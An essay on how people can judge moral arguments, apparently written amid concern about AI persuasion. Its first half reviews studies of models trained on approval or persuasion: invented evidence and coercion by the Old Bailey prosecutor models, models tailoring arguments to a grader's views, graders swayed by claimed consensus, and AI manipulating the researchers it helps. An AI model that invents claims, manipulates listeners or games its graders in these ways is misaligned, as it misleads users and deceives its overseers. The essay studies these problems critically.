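AI developers also have to judge arguments when they train a model to write better ones. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model writes many answers, a person or another model scores them, and a program adjusts the model to write more answers like the high-scoring ones. Michael Dickens wrote in 2026 that a developer who wants to improve a model's moral philosophy would naturally ask it for arguments and have professional philosophers grade them. He wrote that the model would then learn to produce arguments that convince philosophers, whether or not the arguments are correct.

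Dickens worries that an AI system could mislead people about ethics without intending to. He imagines a friendly system, far more capable than people, that makes a mistake about ethics and argues for it so well that humanity permanently takes the wrong path. He would prefer a system that is very good at being correct and bad at persuading people of falsehoods, but he thinks the opposite is much easier to build.

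### How a longer search can find worse arguments

Suppose a model writes several arguments about a moral question, and each has a one in ten chance of being sound and is otherwise misleading. Philosophers score every argument from 0 to 100, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If sound and misleading arguments have the same distribution of scores, having the model write more arguments will tend to raise the highest score, but the argument the developer keeps will still have a one in ten chance of being sound.

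Now suppose that sound arguments score anywhere from 50 to 70 and misleading ones anywhere from 40 to 80, with every score in the range equally likely. Both kinds average 60, but a quarter of the misleading arguments score above 70 and none of the sound ones do. A sound argument can win only if the top score is between 50 and 70, and two in eleven of the arguments in that range are sound. If the model writes n arguments, the probability that the winner is sound is therefore

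(2/11) × (0.775ⁿ − 0.225ⁿ),

where 0.775 is the probability that an argument scores 70 or less, and 0.225 the probability that it scores below 50. The table shows how often the winner is sound. In the last column the judges are better, and mark misleading arguments ten points lower on average, so that these score from 25 to 75:

| Arguments written | Same range of scores | Misleading ones vary more | Misleading ones vary more but average 10 points lower |
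|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 8.3% | 14.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.4% | 8.5% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% |

With the better judges, a short search helps a little, but a long one still does harm, because a few misleading arguments outscore every sound one. Judges can therefore be right on average and still pick a misleading argument. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, since it trains the model to write more of whatever scored well.

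The example assumes that the best misleading arguments score higher than the best sound ones. This is plausible, because an author who can also use false premises has more arguments to choose from. But nobody seems to have measured this for moral arguments, and Aristotle would have expected the best sound arguments to score higher. If he was right, a longer search would help.

### Training for approval and training for persuasion

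In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model on human approval makes its wrong answers more convincing, using questions with known answers. People had a few minutes to check the model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The training did not make the answers more accurate, but it made people more likely to accept wrong ones, by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Other researchers have since found that training models on user feedback can lead them to manipulate users.

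Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models directly for persuasion, using records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror to convict. The juror, a larger language model, output its probability of convicting after each turn, and the prosecutor's reward was mainly the rise in that probability.

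In the harder version, the juror's belief started at 10%. Before training, the two main models raised it by 49 and 37 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points. The number of claims they invented per trial also rose, from about one to more than six. This behavior carried over to tasks they had not trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest methods.

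When the researchers tested one version of a model on claims from different stages of training, it recognised more of the late inventions than the early ones, so the inventions had not become subtler. Anyone with the list of evidence could have exposed them, which counts against the fear that training for persuasion necessarily produces arguments that are hard to refute. But the inventions seem to have worked on the juror, which was an AI model, so training put little pressure on the prosecutor to make them subtler. Training with a more careful juror might have produced inventions that were harder to expose.

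Wei and colleagues then subtracted points for each dishonest or coercive method. After 200 steps, the use of such methods had fallen by more than half, but the models had become only about a quarter more persuasive than before training. The penalty reduced coercion, such as pressing the juror to change its mind, more than falsehood.

Dickens has sketched a similar remedy: penalise a model whenever it convinces its judges of something provably wrong. He doubts that this would work, and wants a model that is actually bad at false persuasion rather than one that pretends to be. The penalty also requires claims that can be checked. In the Old Bailey experiment, an auditing program could compare each claim with the list of evidence. The mere addition argument contains no invented evidence, so the penalty would not apply even if one of the argument's premises is false.

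### Arguing against one's own opinion

Grading for persuasiveness would do less harm if models argued badly for conclusions they would otherwise reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 300 contested questions, including moral dilemmas, several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated each model's usual answer as its prior belief. The models then debated in pairs, arguing both sides of each question, and a weaker model judged the debates.

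All four models were more persuasive when they defended their prior beliefs. But in blind comparisons of single arguments, another model, GPT-5-chat, preferred their arguments against those beliefs. It rated these arguments as clearer, more relevant and offering more evidence.

Carro and colleagues take the first result as support for the premise of AI debate, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that the second result may resemble human behavior, since people find lying demanding and often tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie.

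The judge's own opinions could explain the first result more simply. When the researchers repeated a debate with different debaters, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time. Models that learned from similar text are likely to have similar opinions, so a model that defended its own belief was probably often defending the judge's as well. In that case, the winning arguments did not have to be better, which would fit GPT-5-chat's ratings. When the debaters took turns, the judge also clearly favored whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings.

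In another part of the experiment, the researchers let a model choose which side to argue after reading a description of the judge. They wrote the description so that the judge would probably disagree with the model's prior belief. The models often argued against that belief to suit the judge, but rarely did so without a description. A model in training might likewise learn its graders' opinions and argue for them, which would raise its scores without improving its reasoning.

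### Using AI models as graders

Training requires more arguments than philosophers could read, so AI models would probably do much of the grading. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how easily other people's opinions might sway such a grader. They asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts, or most people, favoured one answer, without giving any reason for it.

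On factual questions, strong pressure toward the right answer corrected 40% of the models' mistakes, and strong pressure toward the wrong one made them abandon 32% of their right answers. On moral questions, where the right answers were the labels in a collection called ETHICS, both figures were about 37%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell helpful from misleading pressure about facts, but not about morals.

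The moral result is weaker than it looks because, before any pressure, the models chose the labelled moral answer only 50.3% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. If a model's first answers are unrelated to the labels, pressure toward a label and pressure away from it should work equally well, since both only push the model to change its answer. The equal rates may therefore reflect only disagreement between the models and the labels, not how well the models judge moral advice.

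The comparison depends less on the labels when it is limited to confident answers. Among the right answers that models gave with more than 90% confidence, misleading pressure overturned 41% of the moral ones and 19% of the factual ones. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the share of right moral answers they abandoned from 37% to 51%. Kim and Flanigan read a sample of the reasoning behind these changes and found that the supposed consensus had corrupted the reasoning itself in 82% of the moral cases.

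Telling the models to judge independently reduced the share of right answers they abandoned to 16%, but they also corrected far fewer of their wrong answers. The models included GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, which are now old, and newer models may be less easily swayed. But if models like these were the graders, a model in training could raise its scores by writing that most ethicists agree with it.

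### Letting each generation grade the next

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful. In a guest post for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he estimated a roughly 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Even if such systems fell short, he expects them to come closer than humans.

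One of his plans assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write. It is easier, for example, to see that Parfit was an excellent philosopher than to be one. Human philosophers would grade AI systems to produce some that were slightly better at philosophy than themselves. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would mark the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with the conclusion.

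One of Forethought's readers replied that it is not at all obvious that people recognise good philosophy more easily than they produce it. Parfit's case gives some support to the idea that recognition is easier, but Huemer is a skilful philosopher too, and the two reached opposite conclusions about the Repugnant Conclusion. Graders who judged only skill might promote both. The plan also requires graders to reject bad arguments that are cleverer than any they could write, which is a different task from admiring good ones. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the grader gave higher quality ratings to arguments for conclusions that the models themselves usually rejected, which suggests a further difficulty.

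Bentham's Bulldog admits that an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case greater skill would lead philosophers to different views. He thinks it more likely that enough skill would reveal the truth, just as anyone who knows enough biology can see that evolution happened. But biologists could check their theory against fossils, breeding and, later, genes.

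Mistakes may also build up. If each generation of graders has a 95% chance of being reliable when the one before it was, the tenth generation after the human philosophers has only about a 60% chance of being reliable. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different systems and trusting them where they agree. Suppose a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and three systems that are each right 80% of the time all accept it. If their errors are independent, the claim is about 98% likely to be true. If they always make the same errors, it is only 80% likely, the same as if one system had accepted it.

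AI models share opinions that may have little to do with truth. Carro and colleagues found that when a dilemma required breaking either the law or a promise, their models consistently put the law first. This agreement does not show whether that is the right priority or a result of similar training.

### Trusting methods that work on other questions

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most promising plan is to find the methods of reasoning that do best on checkable questions and trust them in philosophy. He credits this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several very capable systems to reason in different ways, then test them on questions from mathematics, science and forecasting. One system might give more weight to intuitions, another to simple theories, and a third to judgements about particular cases.

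In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that AI could extend expert knowledge to subjects that people now leave to subjective judgement, including history, philosophy and foreign affairs. He cited the fact that some people forecast events better than others as a reason to expect progress on hard questions. He also stressed that people would need ways to test the advice. If someone asked ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and it recommended rules that favoured the company, they would have good reason to doubt it.

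The main difficulty is getting from checkable questions to moral ones. Two systems could reason identically except about large populations, where one trusts the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion and the other dismisses it. Both would prove the same theorems and make the same forecasts, so a test on those tasks would not distinguish them.

A test that did produce a winner could also mislead. People's intuitions about moving objects are often wrong, so a system that gives little weight to intuitions might do better in physics. It would then give little weight to moral intuitions too and favor Huemer's position over Parfit's, although the test had not shown that moral intuitions are unreliable.

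Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that moral knowledge may require starting from the right intuitions, but replies that if a system with excellent methods in other fields can't be trusted in philosophy, it is hard to see what could be. In the discussion of his post, someone proposed also testing systems on philosophical questions whose answers people are confident about. This would catch a system that defended slavery, but a Southern slaveholder could have used the same test to reject a system that condemned it. Another suggestion was to examine whether a system's principles of reasoning are plausible in themselves, though people would then have to do some of the philosophy they had hoped to leave to the system.

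The plan also asks people to trust an adviser's moral conclusions because the adviser has a good record on other questions, but Jones and colleagues found that a good record can make people accept a wrong answer.

### Whether AI could slow philosophy down

Wei Dai fears that AI will slow philosophical progress, rather than merely speed it up less than progress in other fields. Developers train models with huge amounts of data or with feedback that is quick and easy to get, and philosophy has little of either. Models may therefore become good at producing plausible ideas and convincing people of them before they become good at telling which ones are true. He favours pausing AI development and using the time to work on this problem.

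He also points out how quickly a debate can grow. If every argument draws three replies, and every reply draws three more, ten rounds produce more than 88,000 texts. AI models could write them all quickly, but no philosopher could read them. People would have to let AI systems decide which replies mattered, or answer the question themselves after reading a small part of the debate. Philosophers who have read the same literature already disagree about what it shows.

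Dai suspects that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. Judging by similar subjects, such as the philosophy of mathematics, he thinks this could take decades. But he has also suggested that AI might speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers mostly don't have to wait for experimental results, as scientists often do.

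Bad arguments slow a field down only if they take up time that people would have spent on good ones. Philosophers have always had more to read than they could manage, and have relied on journals, teachers and reputation to choose what to read. Dai mentions chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions, but that evidence concerns individuals, often talking to a chatbot alone, rather than a profession whose members criticise one another. Models could help with the reading if they also wrote good criticism. The experiments on AI graders leave it uncertain whether they can, so Dai's fear is reasonable but still a forecast.

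His claim about metaphilosophy is also questionable. The Pennsylvania Quakers gave up slavery without agreeing on any theory of how moral arguments work. But it took them 88 years after the Germantown protest, and people may have much less time to correct a mistake with AI systems.

### Knowing how to reason well and doing it

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, says an AI system would need both the ability to do philosophy well and the disposition to do so. He sees philosophy partly as deciding how to extend familiar ideas to unfamiliar cases, for example, deciding whether a rule against cruelty forbids medical experiments on pigs. There may be no single correct extension, so he wants AI systems to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

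Carlsmith expects AI systems to become capable of ethical reasoning by default. A system that was better than humans at everything would, by definition, be better at this too, and it could predict how people would extend their ideas. He thinks it is harder to make sure the system reasons as people would when it gives advice. This may be harder in ethics than in other subjects because ethics has no ground truth.

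The Old Bailey experiment supports his distinction. Wei and colleagues trained some prosecutor models to recognise invented evidence with almost perfect accuracy, but those models used about as many dishonest and coercive methods as before. Other models had instructions that listed the forbidden methods. Their written reasoning reflected the list, but they still used the methods. These were small models trained with a reward that favoured cheating, so the results don't show what a more capable system would do under better training.

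Carlsmith's claim that AI systems will become good at philosophy "by default" is doubtful. A system better than humans at everything would be good at philosophy by definition, but developers may first build systems that are much better than people at persuasion and no better at philosophy. Carlsmith agrees that the timing matters and that getting the capability early may take deliberate work. Knowing what people would endorse is also different from knowing what is right. If a system can persuade people of almost anything, their later approval is poor evidence that it reasoned well.

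He does not think that AI systems have to get every philosophical question right. People make moral mistakes all the time, and most do not ruin the future. Dickens worries about mistakes that people cannot undo. Carlsmith would first build systems that follow instructions and don't try to seize control, then use them to help with the subtler problems. When such a system was unsure about a moral question, it could often just ask.

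Carlsmith sees manipulation as an urgent exception, because the systems that help researchers with these problems could already be manipulating them. To prevent this, developers have to decide what counts as manipulation. An outright lie clearly does, but it is harder to say whether a chatbot manipulates a grieving man by telling him only the comforting facts about his father's death. Even if it asks him which facts he wants to hear, it still has to choose how to word the question.

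## Ways to test a moral argument without finding its flaw

A person arguing with a chatbot rarely has time to find the false step in one argument before the next arrives. They can still judge the argument by other evidence, such as how credible its conclusion is or whether the speaker would live by it. All of these tests also reject some sound arguments.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

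The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used one such method against sceptics who denied that anyone can know the external world exists. He held up his hands, said "here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that the external world exists. He also answered a sceptical argument of Russell's by saying he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any of the argument's four assumptions. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so Moore could reject Russell's argument without saying which premise was false.

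Under the rule on adding up doubt, someone who uses Moore's method and is 99% sure that a conclusion is false must have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 99%. If there are three premises, at least one must have at least a 33% chance of being false, which is hard to accept if all three seemed obvious. If there are twenty, a 5% doubt about each is enough. The method is therefore easier to use against a long argument than against a short one like the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

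The American philosopher Thomas Kelly defended Moore's method in 2005. A sceptic's argument depends on a general principle about what knowledge requires, and Kelly held that people should usually trust their judgements about particular cases over principles that conflict with them. Philosophers often reject principles for this reason. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who had justified true beliefs but did not seem to have knowledge, and most philosophers kept their judgement about his cases and gave up the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

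Rinard objects in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that abstract principles sometimes defeat common sense. According to special relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference. A rival theory makes the same predictions and keeps the common-sense view that there is a single right answer. Most physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler. They therefore trust a philosophical premise, that simpler theories are better, more than they trust common sense about time. If this premise can outweigh common sense, other philosophical premises might too.

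McPherson (2009) argues in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* that Moore's method is weaker in ethics. He compares it to a case in which two diners add up their bill and get different totals. If both know that one of them is much better at arithmetic, they can accept her total without rechecking the sums. Confidence in a belief can be similar indirect evidence, but only if confident beliefs tend to be true. Moral confidence has many sources unrelated to truth, including self-interest, disgust and the influence of powerful groups. McPherson notes that Moore himself did not use the method in ethics.

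The essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* warns that the method can license fanaticism. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga compared a religious believer who faces contrary evidence to a man who remembers that he didn't commit a crime, despite convincing evidence that he did. The man is right to trust his memory, but a fanatic can claim the same right to trust his convictions. A slaveholder who was certain that slavery was just could have dismissed every abolitionist argument in this way.

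### Role reversal

Lincoln's note on slavery used the role-reversal test, which means checking whether the person who offers an argument would accept it if it were applied to him. If he drops his general rule as soon as it counts against him, he probably doesn't believe it, so his listeners have less reason to believe it.

Immanuel Kant pointed out a difficulty with the related principle that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. A convicted criminal could use it against the judge, who would not want to go to prison either. The test therefore has to be whether the speaker would accept the rule, not whether he would enjoy the result. A judge can consistently say that if he robbed someone, another judge should sentence him.

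A consistent fanatic also passes the test. The British philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi who sincerely says that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare thought such people were rare, so most defenders of persecution would still fail it.

The test can also lead people to reject a sound argument because the speaker is a hypocrite. Jefferson refused to apply his principle of equality to the people he owned, but a listener who took this as evidence against the principle would have been mistaken.

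### A parallel argument with an absurd conclusion

Gaunilo's perfect island was a test of this kind, since it applied Anselm's reasoning to an island instead of God. Gaunilo wrote that if someone claimed to have proved in this way that the island existed, he would not know who was the greater fool, the speaker or himself for believing it.

If two arguments have the same form and equally good premises, and one has a false conclusion, something must be wrong with the other as well. A critic who builds such a parallel doesn't need to know what is wrong. The arguer then has to point out a relevant difference between the two. This can also help to locate the flaw, as when Anselm's reply about necessary existence stated an assumption that a critic could examine.

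The test assumes that people already know which conclusions are absurd. This is a weakness because a parallel can work in either direction. *One Man's Modus Ponens* gives the example of someone who says it is wrong to eat dogs because they are intelligent and can suffer. The same reasoning applies to pigs. A listener who thinks eating pigs is obviously fine will conclude that the argument about dogs is bad, while another listener will stop eating pork.

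### Discounting persuasiveness

The American psychiatrist Scott Alexander recommends distrusting the feeling of being convinced. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Reading other cranks finally helped, because their theories were almost as convincing but contradicted one another. When several incompatible theories all convince a reader, at most one of them can be true. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to trust the professors.

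His argument is that if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and he should believe whatever he believed before. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the general case:

odds after being convinced = odds before × (chance that a sound argument convinces ÷ chance that a misleading one does).

Suppose 70% of sound arguments convince a listener and 60% of misleading ones do. The ratio of these rates, called the likelihood ratio, is 70 ÷ 60, or about 1.17. If the listener thought an argument was as likely to be sound as misleading, being convinced should raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 54%. If he gave a claim a 5% chance of being true, he would need to be convinced by about twenty independent arguments of this quality before he should think the claim slightly more likely true than false.

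The ratio differs between people and subjects. An expert who is convinced by only 10% of misleading arguments has a ratio of 7, so a convincing argument should raise their confidence from 50% to about 88%. Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and ignores it only in fields where he knows little and deceptive arguments are common. But people have to estimate their own ratio, and they get little feedback in ethics, whereas a reader of pseudohistory can at least compare his verdicts with those of archaeologists.

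Alexander admits that the habit has a drawback. He thinks only people who lack it can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, although they are also more likely to become terrorists or to believe in quack medicine.

### Asking those who would bear the cost

Another method is to put the argument to the people who would suffer if others acted on it. They often know things the arguer doesn't, and they have the strongest motive to look for a mistake, so the argument has passed a hard test if they understand it and still agree. A patient's request to die gives a doctor a reason that Binding's committee could never have had for killing someone who hadn't asked to die.

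But the same motive biases the people who stand to lose. Freeing slaves cost slaveholders a great deal of money, and a test that gave them a veto would have preserved slavery. One could exclude the loss of an unjust advantage, but people would then have to decide what is unjust before they could use the test.

The people affected may also disagree. In 1889, 104 British women published an appeal against giving women the vote. Infants, animals and people not yet born cannot answer, and whoever speaks for them may get it wrong, as the parents in Meltzer's survey may have done. Even so, asking some of the people affected usually provides evidence that outsiders miss when they argue with each other.

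### Two arguments that the tests could have stopped

The main objection to these methods is that they also block moral progress, because a sound argument against an accepted practice has a conclusion that most people find shocking.

In 1792 Thomas Taylor, an English translator of Plato, anonymously published a parody of Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* and Mary Wollstonecraft's defence of the rights of women. In the text, reprinted as *The English Platonist Vindicates the Rights of Brutes* (2017), Taylor pretends to extend their reasoning to animals. He argues that a just God must have made all things equally good, so a lion's strength or a spider's skill at spinning makes up for any lack of reason. He also claims to look forward to treatises on the rights of vegetables and minerals.

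*A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* (2008), a blog post with the same title as Taylor's pamphlet, reconstructs his argument in three lines: if women have rights, then animals have rights; animals do not have rights; therefore, women do not have rights. The argument is valid, but it shows at most that a person cannot consistently believe that women have rights, that animals have none, and that rights for women imply rights for animals. Taylor expected his readers to give up rights for women. They could instead point to a relevant difference between women and animals, or accept that animals have rights too.

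Taylor took much of his satirical case for animals from Porphyry, a Greek philosopher who meant it seriously. Porphyry argued that animals have some reason, though less than people, just as partridges can fly, though more slowly than hawks. Yücel (2024), in *The Place of Animals in Wollstonecraft's Early Educational Writings*, asks whether the satire unintentionally offers a defence of animal rights that Wollstonecraft's own arguments contain. The view Taylor presented as absurd is now a respectable position in philosophy.

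The philosopher Jeremy Bentham reached a conclusion that was even more shocking at the time. In *Offences Against One's Self*, written in about 1785, he argued that the law should not punish "paederasty". Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, explains that in these manuscripts the word means consensual sex between adult men. The penalty in England was hanging. Bentham wrote that he had been "tormenting" himself "for years" to find a sufficient reason for such severity, but could find none.

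Bentham looked for several kinds of harm in sex between men. He found that it caused the participants no pain, since both were willing, and did not alarm anyone else, since nobody had to fear becoming a victim. Montesquieu had claimed that it weakened men, but Bentham replied that it was common among Greek and Roman soldiers, whom people generally thought braver than modern ones. Voltaire had said that it would destroy mankind if it became general. Bentham answered that less than a hundredth of men's sexual activity was enough to maintain the population. He also drew a parallel with celibacy, which really would end the human race if everyone practised it. By the same reasoning, he argued, anyone who would burn men alive for the sake of population ought to roast monks over a slow fire.

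An English reader of 1785 could have rejected Bentham's argument by Moore's method, since he was probably more certain that the act was a crime than that punishment requires a harm. He could also have dismissed it on the grounds that a clever philosopher can make anything sound reasonable. Bentham himself called such acts abominations, though perhaps partly out of caution.

Role reversal and asking those who would be harmed would have favoured both Bentham and Wollstonecraft. In Bentham's case, few judges would have accepted being hanged for their own private pleasures, and the men facing execution would obviously have objected. Both methods bring in evidence from outside the listener's existing opinions, whereas Moore's method and the discount on persuasiveness mostly protect those opinions. A parallel argument can do either, depending on what the listener finds absurd.

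### How many sound arguments a test loses

Suppose people meet 1,000 arguments for shocking moral conclusions, and 50 of them are sound. A test stops 90% of the misleading arguments and 60% of the sound ones. The last row adds a second test with the same success rates, whose mistakes are independent of the first:

| | Sound | Misleading | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 50 | 950 | 5% |
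| After one test | 20 | 95 | 17% |
| After two tests | 8 | about 10 | 46% |

With one test, 115 arguments pass, and each is more than three times as likely to be sound as an argument chosen at random. But most of the 115 are still misleading, and the test has stopped 30 of the 50 sound arguments. Adding the second test improves the odds again but raises the number of sound arguments stopped to 42. Real tests would probably overlap more than this, because tests that rely on the same existing opinions tend to stop the same arguments.

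Whether one test is worth using depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. The test stops 855 misleading arguments and 30 sound ones. If people would otherwise act on every argument they heard, it does more good than harm as long as losing a sound argument is, on average, less than 28.5 times as bad as acting on a misleading one. The ratio may sometimes be higher than that. Missing the case against slavery, for example, was far worse than giving up a harmless custom for a bad reason.

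These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. People remember Wollstonecraft and Bentham because later generations came to agree with them, which makes shocking arguments look more reliable than they are. If only 5 of the 1,000 were sound, the same test would pass 2 sound arguments and about 100 misleading ones.

### Taking an argument seriously without acting on it

People can refuse to act on an argument while they keep looking for its mistake. In Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for a person's money and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the promise is, the stranger can name a reward so large that the expected gain seems to justify paying. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander writes that he has never heard a coherent argument against this reasoning and has never met anyone who fully lives by it.

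The same attitude suits many moral arguments. A listener can admit that he has no answer, discuss the argument with people who disagree, and look for evidence about its factual premises. If people don't accept a sound argument because it failed a test, someone can still return to it later.

How long to wait before acting on a moral argument depends partly on whether people could undo a mistake. Holmes defended sterilisation and Binding defended killing, which nobody could reverse, so there was a strong case for waiting until the objections had answers. Bentham wanted to end a penalty under which men were hanged. Parliament could have restored the penalty if he was wrong, whereas waiting risked more hangings that nobody could undo.

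Waiting is also a decision, and it favours whoever benefits from the present arrangement. Someone who thinks an argument has a 17% chance of being sound should act on it if wrongly ignoring it would be at least five times as bad as wrongly following it. But this rule is unreliable if he accepts whatever stakes the arguer claims. Trotsky claimed that the liberation of mankind was at stake, and like the stranger in Pascal's Mugging, he could make the promised benefit as large as he needed. Stakes are better evidence when people can already see them, as they could on a plantation or at a public hanging.

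Bentham himself went on thinking about the argument for decades but, with good reason, feared the reaction and did not publish it. At about the time he wrote the essay, a scandal over a relationship with a young man drove the writer William Beckford abroad, even though Beckford was, according to The New Republic's *Homophobia in England, 19th-century*, the richest man in England. Bentham's silence protected him, but it also kept his contemporaries from testing or using his reasoning. A fragment of the essay appeared in 1931 and the full text in 1978, eleven years after Parliament had legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales.

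Publishing it in 1785 might have changed nothing. But a delay does less harm if people use it to look for evidence, and some soon became available. France left the offence out of its new penal code in 1791, and its population kept growing. English legislators could have seen from this that Voltaire's fear was groundless, but English courts went on hanging men for the offence until 1835.
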